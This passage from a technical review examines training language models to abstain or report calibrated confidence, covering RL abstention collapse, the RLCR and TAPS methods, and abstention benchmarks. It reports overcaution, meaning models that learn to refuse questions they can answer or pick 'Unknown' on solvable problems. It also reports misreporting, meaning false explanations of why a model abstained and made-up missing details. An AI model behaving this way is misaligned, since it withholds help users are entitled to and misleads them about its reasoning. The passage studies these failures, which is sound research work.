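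If one response in a group of $G$ answers and the rest abstain, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ when it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ when it is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever right answers are more common than wrong ones, so the threshold moves from $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ to 1/2. With $\lambda = 4$, the model would learn to answer questions it has a 50% to 80% chance of getting right, which the penalty was meant to discourage.

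This happens only when the model answers much less than once per group. When it answers more often, the intended penalty still pushes it towards abstaining on those questions. The two pressures balance at roughly one answer per group, so the number of samples per group sets how often the model answers them.

Che and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training a small decision layer on a frozen language model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same push. They also showed that discarding groups in which every response earns the same reward, a common way to save computation, doesn't prevent the collapse.

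### What happened in the 1.5B and 7B models

Che and colleagues then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. They chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. Each response had to start with a one-token marker for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could directly read the probability of answering. Their training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out the second problem as the cause.

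The researchers tracked 500 separate questions of the kind the model usually got right. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge but stopped using it.

In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the push from the reward measured zero in the collapsed model and 108 in the control. The pull back to the starting model had also almost vanished.

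A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, even though that model initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, then recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering had returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65. The collapse is not always permanent, but few developers would continue a run for thousands of steps after the model stopped answering.

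These experiments deliberately create the conditions for a collapse, and they test a forced choice between two tokens, not refusals in free text. Che and colleagues think TruthRL avoided the problem because it uses $\lambda = 1$ and because retrieved passages probably gave answering a positive average reward. This doesn't fully explain the tests without retrieval, where Qwen2.5-7B started with 31% right and 48% wrong on CRAG. Always answering would have lost points, yet after training the model still answered about a third of the questions. Perhaps its decision to answer depended on more than one shared signal.

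The results in Reinforced Hesitation seem to match the theory more closely. At a penalty of 20, its model abstained on every puzzle. At a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning when to abstain, but it could also be a brief version of the collapse and recovery in the 7B run.

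### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues fix this by removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Developers apply the threshold only once the model is in use. Since every response in training contains an answer to grade, the model can't cut off its own feedback by refusing.

The Brier rule scores the report. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the penalty is $(Y - c)^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

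$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = p$. Take an answer with a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 0.7 costs $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$ on average. Reporting 0.5 costs 0.25, and reporting 1 costs 0.30, so honesty is the cheapest option. A developer who sets $\lambda = 1$ would show this answer, because 0.7 is above 0.5. With $\lambda = 4$, the cutoff is 0.8 and the user would see "I don't know". The same model can serve both, whereas Reinforced Hesitation needed a separate model for each penalty.

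The Brier rule can't be the only reward. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, report zero confidence and pay no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding one point for a right answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

$$R = Y - (Y - c)^2.$$

When the reported confidence is accurate, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore always earns more on average, and a deliberate error earns nothing. The logarithmic rule, another common way to score probabilities, would not work here because a deliberate error could earn more than an honest attempt. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right and the model reports that confidence, the average log score is −0.50, and adding the average correctness reward of 0.2 gives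 −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

An average reward of $p^2$ also has a weakness. When $p$ is close to zero, small improvements add almost nothing to the reward. For example, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier rule, and they used a weight of 2 in their experiments. The average reward is then $p + p^2$, so the same improvement adds 0.11.

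They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the mix of questions that had caused the collapse. Among questions the model usually got right, the share it answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%, and the 7B model reached 98%. In both cases the confidence came from a probe on the model's activations, so the experiments don't show whether the fix works when the model writes its confidence as text.

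Damani and colleagues did use written confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then wrote its confidence as a number. The table compares this model with a Qwen2.5-7B trained only to be correct. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

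| Test and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers. RLCR fixed the calibration on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy, but it improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones more modestly. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained only on correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. On the other datasets, their AUROC was only 0.60.

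The remaining calibration error of 0.21 on the other datasets makes it harder for developers to set a confidence cutoff. On a new kind of question, an answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 may be much less than 80% likely to be right, so developers would need graded examples of that kind to choose the cutoff.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained in the style of RLCR on MATH. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation earned more points whenever errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was high. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if confidence is above 91%, and small errors in reported confidence near that threshold can change many decisions. Training the model to abstain can therefore work better than thresholding its confidence, provided that the model doesn't collapse into abstaining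 too often. Developers can check for this during training by tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right, since average reward can rise even as the model collapses.

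## Fewer false answers or fewer answers

Refusal-aware tuning and reinforcement learning can both reduce false answers, but they usually also make the model answer less often. Withholding answers at random would remove some of the false ones too, and the scores most papers report don't separate this effect from better judgement about which answers to withhold.

### What random withholding does to the usual scores

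Suppose a model answers a share $A$ of all questions correctly and a share $W$ wrongly. A program then withholds a fraction $f$ of its answers at random. Three common scores change as follows:

$$A \to (1-f)A, \qquad W \to (1-f)W, \qquad A - W \to (1-f)(A-W).$$

Here $W$, which most research papers call the hallucination rate, falls even though the model's decisions have not improved. Accuracy, $A$, falls too. The difference $A-W$ moves towards zero, so it appears to improve for any model that starts with more wrong answers than right ones. Risk, $W/(A+W)$, stays the same on average.

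In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of how each score counts an abstention. Accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus the hallucination rate puts it halfway between. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model gives far fewer false answers (0.05% of questions against 8%) but also far fewer right ones (4.95% against 72%). The model that answers more might also be right 99% of the time on the 5% of questions it is most confident about, but these figures wouldn't show whether it is.

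In one test by Wei and colleagues, the least useful model had the lowest hallucination rate. They gave GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to models trained on factual questions. The R-Tuning model got only 6.4% of the problems wrong, about half of TruthRL's 12.7%. But it declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, while TruthRL solved 84.6%. Calculated from these figures, the risk, or share of attempted problems answered wrongly, was 73% for the R-Tuning model and 13% for TruthRL.

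### Recalculating TruthRL's results

The same calculation changes how to interpret the results on factual questions. The next table is for Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG without retrieved passages. Wei and colleagues published the first three columns of figures. The last two aren't in their paper but follow from it by simple arithmetic.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Coverage | Right among answers given |
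|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 30.6% | 48.1% | −17.4 | 79% | 39% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.3% | 75.7% | −51.5 | 100% | 24% |
| R-Tuning | 14.5% | 21.9% | −7.5 | 36% | 40% |
| Two-level reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | −29.2 | 100% | 35% |
| TruthRL | 24.9% | 8.7% | 16.2 | 34% | 74% |

R-Tuning more than halved the prompted model's wrong answers and improved the difference by 10 points. Random withholding would have done nearly the same. If a program had discarded enough of the prompted model's answers at random to reach R-Tuning's coverage, 14.2% of the questions would have had right answers and 22.2% wrong ones. The difference would have been −8.1. (A model that always said "I don't know" would have scored 0, better than every row except TruthRL.)

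Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, however, R-Tuning's abstentions don't look random. Randomly withholding the fine-tuned model's answers until it answered as many questions as the R-Tuning model would have left only 8.8% of questions answered correctly and 27.6% incorrectly. Most likely, fine-tuning on the reference answers made the model worse at answering, and R-Tuning roughly made up for this by better selecting which answers to withhold. Some of its lead over ordinary fine-tuning may also come from better answers, since this version of R-Tuning replaced the answers the model could never produce with "I don't know" instead of training the model to give them.

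With Llama 3.1 8B on the same test, R-Tuning did worse than discarding the prompted model's answers at random. It got 25.8% right and 39.5% wrong, whereas random discarding would have left about 31% right and 34% wrong.

TruthRL clearly did more than withhold answers at random. Random withholding from the prompted model would have left 20.5% of the questions with wrong answers, but TruthRL left 8.7%. Its risk was 26% and R-Tuning's was 60%, though the two answered almost the same share of questions. The table can't show whether TruthRL became better at choosing what to withhold or better at answering. The two-level reward, which gave the model no reason to abstain, raised right answers from 30.6% to 35.3%, so reinforcement learning can improve the answers by itself.

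### Splitting risk into two abilities

When two systems start from the same model and answer the same share of questions, one can have a lower risk only if it produced fewer wrong answers or if more of the answers it withheld were wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues turn this into an exact formula by counting errors.

Let the starting model answer all $N$ questions and get a share $r_0$ of them wrong. After training, the model answers a share $c$ and withholds the rest. Some of its wrong answers have become right, and some right ones have become wrong. The number of errors left is the original number, minus the net number of corrections, minus the number of originally wrong answers that the model now withholds. Dividing by the $cN$ questions still answered gives

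$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is answering ability, the net number of corrections divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is distinguishing ability, the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. Withholding at random gives $G_{\text{dis}} = r_0$ on average.

Suppose a starting model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and two trained versions of it, A and B, each answer 70 of those questions and get 12 wrong. Model A changed no answers and withheld 30, of which 28 were wrong, so its risk is $40/70 - 28/70$. Model B corrected four wrong answers and withheld 30 answers, of which 24 were wrong, so its risk is $40/70 - 4/70 - 24/70$. Both have a risk of 17%, even though model A is better at recognising its mistakes.

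An abstaining model gives no answer to grade, so the formula scores each abstention by the starting model's answer to the same question. This produces errors when training changes what the model knows. An over-refusal counts as a good decision if the model learned the answer during training, and a sensible abstention counts as a bad one if the model forgot it. These errors partly cancel, but the totals don't show by how much.

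### TruthRL against a filter on the untrained model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this formula to compare TruthRL with a filter that withholds the starting model's least confident answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) without retrieved passages. For each of the nine combinations of model and question set, they trained a separate model on 5,000 to 10,000 questions and tested it on 3,610 to 11,313 others from the same set. To apply the filter, they ranked the starting model's answers by confidence and kept just enough of the most confident ones to match the trained model's coverage.

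One language model graded the answers during training and a different one graded the tests, so a model couldn't raise its test score by learning the training grader's quirks. The test grader's judgments matched people's on 91% of 300 outputs. It rejected 25 answers that people had marked correct and accepted only one that they had not. This strictness somewhat overstates every system's risk. The match rate was similar before and after training, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the differences between methods.

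The table shows the formula applied to Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where both systems answered 72.7% of the questions. The filter uses semantic entropy over ten samples. Some of the figures, given in percentage points, are calculated from the published ones.

| System | $r_0/c$ | Removed by better answers | Removed by withholding | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 54.7 | 6.1 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| Starting model with filter | 54.7 | 0 | 32.6 | 22.1 |

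TruthRL's whole advantage comes from the answers. The filter was very slightly better at choosing which ones to withhold.

The other combinations look similar. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer were ones the starting model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the semantic-entropy filter. The filter's share was higher in six of the nine cases, and the two shares never differed by more than 1.4 points. TruthRL scored higher on answering ability in all nine, by 5.1 points on average.

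Comparing TruthRL only with a weaker filter such as token probability, where the figure was 59%, would instead have suggested that abstention training greatly improves judgement.

Averages of $G_{\text{dis}}$ can also be misleading, because its effect on risk depends on coverage. One point of distinguishing ability changes risk by four points at 20% coverage, but by a ninth of a point at 90%. With Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where coverage was 20%, the filter's one-point lead in distinguishing ability outweighed TruthRL's better answers, so the untrained model had the lower risk (28.5% against 31.5%). Weighting each case by this effect gives a similar overall result. TruthRL's average risk was 4.4 points lower than the filter's. Its better answers lowered risk by about 5 points, and its slightly worse withholding raised it by about 0.7 points.

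A similar result had appeared in ordinary classification, where a program sorts inputs into fixed categories. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that the gains from training classifiers to reject difficult inputs could come from better classification rather than a better way of rejecting them.

### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If abstention training helps mainly by improving the answers, developers could train for accuracy alone and leave abstention to a filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". It has two stages:

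1. Train the model by reinforcement learning with the two-level reward. The prompt doesn't offer the option of abstaining.
2. Score the trained model's confidence in each answer, and show the user "I don't know" when the score is below a cutoff.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the two-level reward produced the most right answers but also many false ones. The false answers matter less here because the filter may catch them before the user sees them.

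They compared TAPS with TruthRL, R-Tuning and a newer method, UCPO (Zeng and colleagues, 2026). UCPO uses the same three outcomes as TruthRL but adjusts the advantage of abstaining during training, to stop the model from settling into a narrow pattern of abstention. They used the main version of R-Tuning and counted "I am unsure" as an abstention.

The table shows average risk over the nine combinations. Each row compares systems at the coverage of the method named in that row, so risks can't be compared across rows.

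| Method | Average coverage | Method's own risk | Starting model, entropy filter | Starting model, probe | TAPS, entropy filter | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |

The untrained model with an entropy filter had a lower risk than R-Tuning in all nine cases, so a developer would have done better to skip the training and filter the model's answers. This agrees with the recalculated figures above, although Wei and colleagues used a different version of R-Tuning and different questions.

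UCPO did worse than the same filter in eight of the nine cases. Its coverage ranged from 15% to 74%, and was sometimes higher where the model's answers were wrong more often. With UCPO, Qwen3-8B answered 41% of the questions on PopQA and got 72% of those answers wrong, but on Natural Questions it answered only 17% and got 35% of those wrong.

TruthRL is much harder to beat. Across the nine combinations and three rewards for abstaining, TAPS with a probe had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average over all 27. But that lead comes from Qwen3-8B, the one model that reasons at length before answering, where TAPS's risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher. The two methods seem equal there, even though TAPS never trains the model to abstain.

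### Keeping the filter useful after training

Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers in every case, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it could damage the signals a filter relies on. For Llama 3.1 8B, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy all got noticeably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe was less affected because the researchers fitted a new one to the trained model's activations. The better answers usually outweighed the damage. At matched coverage, accuracy training lowered the filtered model's risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average.

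A filter also lets a developer choose the coverage afterwards by moving the cutoff. TruthRL offers much less control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, and in eight of the nine cases the coverage of the three resulting models differed by less than 5 points. With Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, the model trained with the highest reward for abstaining answered slightly more questions than the other two.

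Smaller rewards for abstaining didn't help. With a reward of −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, although answering still has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. Raising the reward further made little difference. Wei and colleagues had been able to adjust coverage more on CRAG with retrieved passages, so how much the reward can change coverage seems to depend on the task.

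Developers can also add a filter to TruthRL, but it can't recover answers the model has declined to give. In a test with Qwen3-8B, a probe on TruthRL's answers sometimes gave a lower risk than TAPS on Natural Questions and PopQA when coverage was low. TAPS did better near TruthRL's original coverage, and the two were about equal on TriviaQA. Abstention training may therefore help very cautious systems, though the test covered only one model and three question sets.

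The study was also limited to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and to questions with short factual answers that the models had to recall from memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave larger models, retrieved documents and tasks with many steps for later work. They excluded questions on which any of the compared systems gave an unusable output, such as endless repetition. Most of these failures came from the untrained models, so the filter might look worse if the failures counted as errors.

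The training and test questions also came from the same set, which favours a probe because probes transfer poorly between different kinds of task. Wei and colleagues trained TruthRL only on CRAG and found that it also gave fewer false answers on three other question sets. TruthRL might therefore compare better with the probe on unfamiliar questions than it did in this test.

### Did TruthRL learn where its knowledge ends?

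Wei and colleagues attribute their results to the trained model being better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. Their main evidence comes from a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. Given retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B trained with TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of these questions and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. Models trained by ordinary fine-tuning or with the two-level reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

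This rules out random withholding, since the same model abstained on only 24% of CRAG questions overall. But it doesn't show that training created the ability to identify hard questions. The models it was compared with had either learned never to abstain or seldom abstained, and nobody applied a confidence filter to their answers. It might have been possible to identify the same hard questions from the starting model's own samples.

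Another test by Wei and colleagues uses comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger. Models are prone to guess on these because the question contains the possible answers. TruthRL cut wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5%, and they present this as robustness to questions where fabrication is likely. But most of the improvement came from answering correctly. I calculate from their figures that right answers rose by 19.4 points and abstentions by only 3.9.

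Their preliminary experiments also suggest that the model had some of this ability before training. When they sampled Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly and took the most common response, taking more samples led to fewer false answers, more correct ones and more abstentions. Fine-tuning for accuracy alone almost eliminated the abstentions.

On CRAG with retrieved passages, TruthRL still produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the starting model, so it was better regardless of how much an abstention is worth. It was also as good at choosing when to abstain as a ten-sample filter while generating only one response, which saves a lot of computation when the model is in use (a probe saves about as much). In the comparison at matched coverage, though, it chose no better than a good filter applied to the starting model. The claim about "recognising the knowledge boundary" therefore holds if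 the phrase means acting on information the model already had, but the evidence so far is against it if the phrase means having better information about which answers are wrong.

### Current models on AA-Omniscience

Outsiders can't repeat this comparison on the leading commercial models, because it requires access to the model as it was before abstention training. They can still measure how often each released model answers and how often it is wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score at the time, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

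Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the test, released version 1.1 in October. The company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

The company's hallucination rate differs from the one in most research papers. Artificial Analysis defines it as

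$$H = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

Unlike risk, this rate leaves right answers out of the denominator and includes abstentions.

As of early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The table compares two of these models with a hypothetical version of Fable 5.1 that withholds half its answers at random. Several figures are calculated from the published scores and exclude partial answers.

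| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Net score | Hallucination rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 63% | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 46 | 69% | 24% |
| Fable 5.1, half withheld at random | 34% | 11% | 45% | 23 | 17% | 24% |

Withholding answers at random would cut Fable 5.1's hallucination rate from 69% to 17%, nearly as low as Carbon's, without improving its judgement of when to answer. The net score would halve, so it penalises the lost answers, but it still doesn't distinguish the model's knowledge from its judgement.

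Carbon and Fable 5.1 answer very different shares of the questions, so Carbon's much lower risk doesn't show which model is better at recognising its mistakes. To match Carbon's coverage and risk, Fable 5.1 would have to withhold its answers to another 27% of the questions, and about 65% of those answers would have to be wrong. The entropy filter did better than that in all nine tests on small models, though those models also had more wrong answers to find. Fable 5.1 may therefore be about as good as Carbon at telling its right answers from its wrong ones and just have a lower threshold for answering, but the published scores can't show whether that's the case.

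The hallucination rate can also make a small change look large. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the rate on the older version of the test had risen from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%. These figures mean that wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, and risk from about 25% to 26%. The rate rose by 9 points partly because Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, which left fewer questions in the denominator.

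At the other extreme, the lowest rate on the older version was 1%. Artificial Analysis' page for *AA-Omniscience* lists it for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that is not among the leaders in accuracy. A model can reach such a rate by declining almost everything it can't answer, even if it can answer very little.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test contributes up to 10 points out of 100 to the company's overall ranking, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. A model that always answers and gets 40% right would earn 4 points for accuracy and none for its hallucination rate, while a model that refuses every question would earn 5 points in total. This weighting can therefore reward models with low accuracy for refusing everything, whereas Kalai and colleagues criticised benchmarks that reward guessing.

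### Why these scores don't test a training method

Even a perfect measure of a model's judgement wouldn't show what produced that judgement, because the models on the list differ in size, pretraining data, reasoning effort and every later stage of training. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that among models with downloadable weights, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises strongly with the number of parameters. A bigger model can therefore get a better net score even if its developers teach it to abstain in the same way.

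Some scores include answers from more than one model. When the company tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system flagged some requests for safety and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the company's tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. In the September test of Fable 5.1, other models produced about 4% of the output.

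Memorising test questions doesn't seem to explain the results. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Developers could make their models much easier to compare by publishing a confidence score with each benchmark answer. Anyone could then calculate risk at the same coverage for Carbon and Fable 5.1. To attribute an improvement to a particular kind of honesty training, developers would also need to publish the same model's results just before and just after that training, and the earlier version's results with a good filter.

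## What learned refusals respond to

Coverage and risk show how often a model abstains and how often its answers are wrong, but not what triggers the abstentions. A model trained to say "I don't know" may do so because it doesn't know the fact, but it may also be responding to features of the prompt that tend to accompany missing knowledge, such as an obscure name or an option labelled "Unknown". Researchers can separate these causes by changing the prompt without changing what the model needs to know, or by changing the model's activations while keeping the prompt the same.

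### Adding an "Unknown" option

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompt. The 2026 revision tests three commercial models on 1,000 logic problems that all have a definite answer. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true or false. Half the problems come from FLD, a computer-generated set whose problems need up to 20 steps of deduction, and half come from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language.

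The models answered each problem once with the options "True" and "False", and once with "Unknown" as a third option. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Model and problems | Right, two options | Right, three options | Chose "Unknown" | Right when it chose "True" or "False" |
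|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

The models abstained selectively. In all six cases, they were right more often when they committed to an answer than they had been with two options. Average risk fell from about 21% to 9%, whereas random abstention would have left it at 21%. But the models gave up about 20 right answers per 100 problems to avoid about 15 wrong ones, so the extra option helps only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.4 points for every point a right answer earns.

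The label on the abstention option hardly mattered. Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know", and then with the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean". Even these changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that models may learn to imitate the surface pattern of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. Their result shows that the models will use any spare option to abstain, but a model that really was unsure might do the same if that option was its only way to avoid committing to an answer.

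### How to read the 66%

Ling and colleagues next took the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and removed that option. The models now got about 66% right, which is less impressive than it sounds because guessing would get 50%. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $\alpha$ of these problems and tosses a coin on the rest. Then

$$\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha) = 0.66, \qquad \alpha = 0.32.$$

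On this assumption, the models had the answer in about a third of the cases where they abstained. The share varied widely between models and problem sets. After the option to abstain was removed, accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83%. The lowest figure, for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, is no better than chance.

The same 66% could also mean that the model had about a two-in-three chance on every problem. Abstaining would then be the right decision whenever a wrong answer loses more than two points. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but sampling each problem repeatedly without the extra option could.

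Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because it had no answer. The models gave the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, but all of those problems had answers. A developer therefore shouldn't use such explanations to decide which questions are outside a model's knowledge.

Both datasets also contain problems whose premises don't settle the conclusion, and for those, "Unknown" is the correct answer. The models chose it on 85.1% of them. A model that chooses "Unknown" for a solvable problem may therefore be making an error of logic rather than admitting that it lacks knowledge. To avoid a similar confusion when testing Abstain-R1, Liang and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option from multiple-choice questions, because a question with that option always has something correct to choose.

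The effect nearly disappeared on multiple-choice questions. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average across four question sets, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any set. Three sets test science, medicine and general academic knowledge, so they are closer to the questions in most honesty training. The fourth, LogiQA, tests logic, so the subject of logic alone doesn't explain the large effect on true/false problems. None of the experiments used open questions such as "Who wrote this book?", so they don't show how often an ordinary factual refusal has the same cause.

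### The role of instruction tuning

Ling and colleagues argue that the models work out the right answer but their last layers then override it. The evidence for the first half of this claim is weak. A separate classifier classified the models' written reasoning on the problems where they had abstained as pointing to the right answer 40.6% of the time and to the opposite one 37.4% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and rely mainly on the 66% result.

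The evidence about the last layers is stronger. The researchers used a logit lens, which estimates how likely each layer makes a given next token by applying the model's final output step to that layer's vectors. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 33 layers in this analysis, adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" sharply only in the last eight. The average rise in log-probability over those layers was 13.9 in the version with supervised instruction tuning, 4.7 in the pretrained version and 0.6 in a version trained from the pretrained one by reinforcement learning alone. This links the late rise to instruction tuning. The researchers didn't check whether the middle layers favoured the right answer.

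Comparisons within the Gemma 4 family also point to instruction tuning. In the two smallest models, it raised both accuracy and the number of unnecessary abstentions. On FLD, their unnecessary abstention rose by roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two largest models, instruction tuning still raised accuracy, but most of the extra abstention disappeared.

Ling and colleagues suggest that the target in the training data can be "unknown" either because a problem has no answer or because it is too hard for the model, with no indication of which reason applies. The model may then learn a broad rule, such as choosing "Unknown" whenever the option is there and the problem looks hard. This explanation fits the finding that abstention rose with the number of reasoning steps, but they didn't test it by training a model on data that separates the two reasons.

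### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

Models can also abstain too little. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some leave out a necessary detail, for example by asking how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg without stating its weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask about recent events, depend on personal opinion, leave the user's intention unclear, or have no settled answer.

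To measure the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants their developers had started from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on maths and science problems with essential information removed, although they answered the intact problems better. Giving one of them, s1.1, more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

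The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Training that rewards only correct answers could explain this, since it gives a model no reason to stop at "the weight is missing". Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, and abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the drop may be smaller or larger in current ones. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, which again shows how much the behaviour depends on instructions.

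Neither study directly measures whether a model recognises the limits of its own knowledge. The premises of Ling and colleagues' logic problems contain everything needed to solve them, and most questions in *AbstentionBench* have no definite answer for anyone. The next table compares what the two studies measure with what honesty training usually targets.

| Question | Why a model might abstain | Which models should abstain |
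|---|---|---|
| How much prednisone should this dog get? | The weight is missing | All of them |
| Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? | The novel is fictional | All of them |
| What is the spin-off film about Han Solo called? | The model hasn't learned the title | Only those that can't answer reliably |

A model can notice the missing weight by reading the question carefully. The Han Solo question has no such flaw, so the model needs some internal sign that it can't recall the title. Training on the first kind of question may therefore do little to improve refusals on the third, and a good score on unanswerable questions doesn't show that a model will admit when it doesn't know an ordinary fact.

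Questions about invented names fall in between. Nobody can answer the question about *Starlight Reverie*, but its wording doesn't show this, so the model has to recognize that the title is unfamiliar. Researchers like such questions because they can be fairly sure that no model can answer them. But these questions only test how a model handles unfamiliar names, and a model can also lack facts about famous people.

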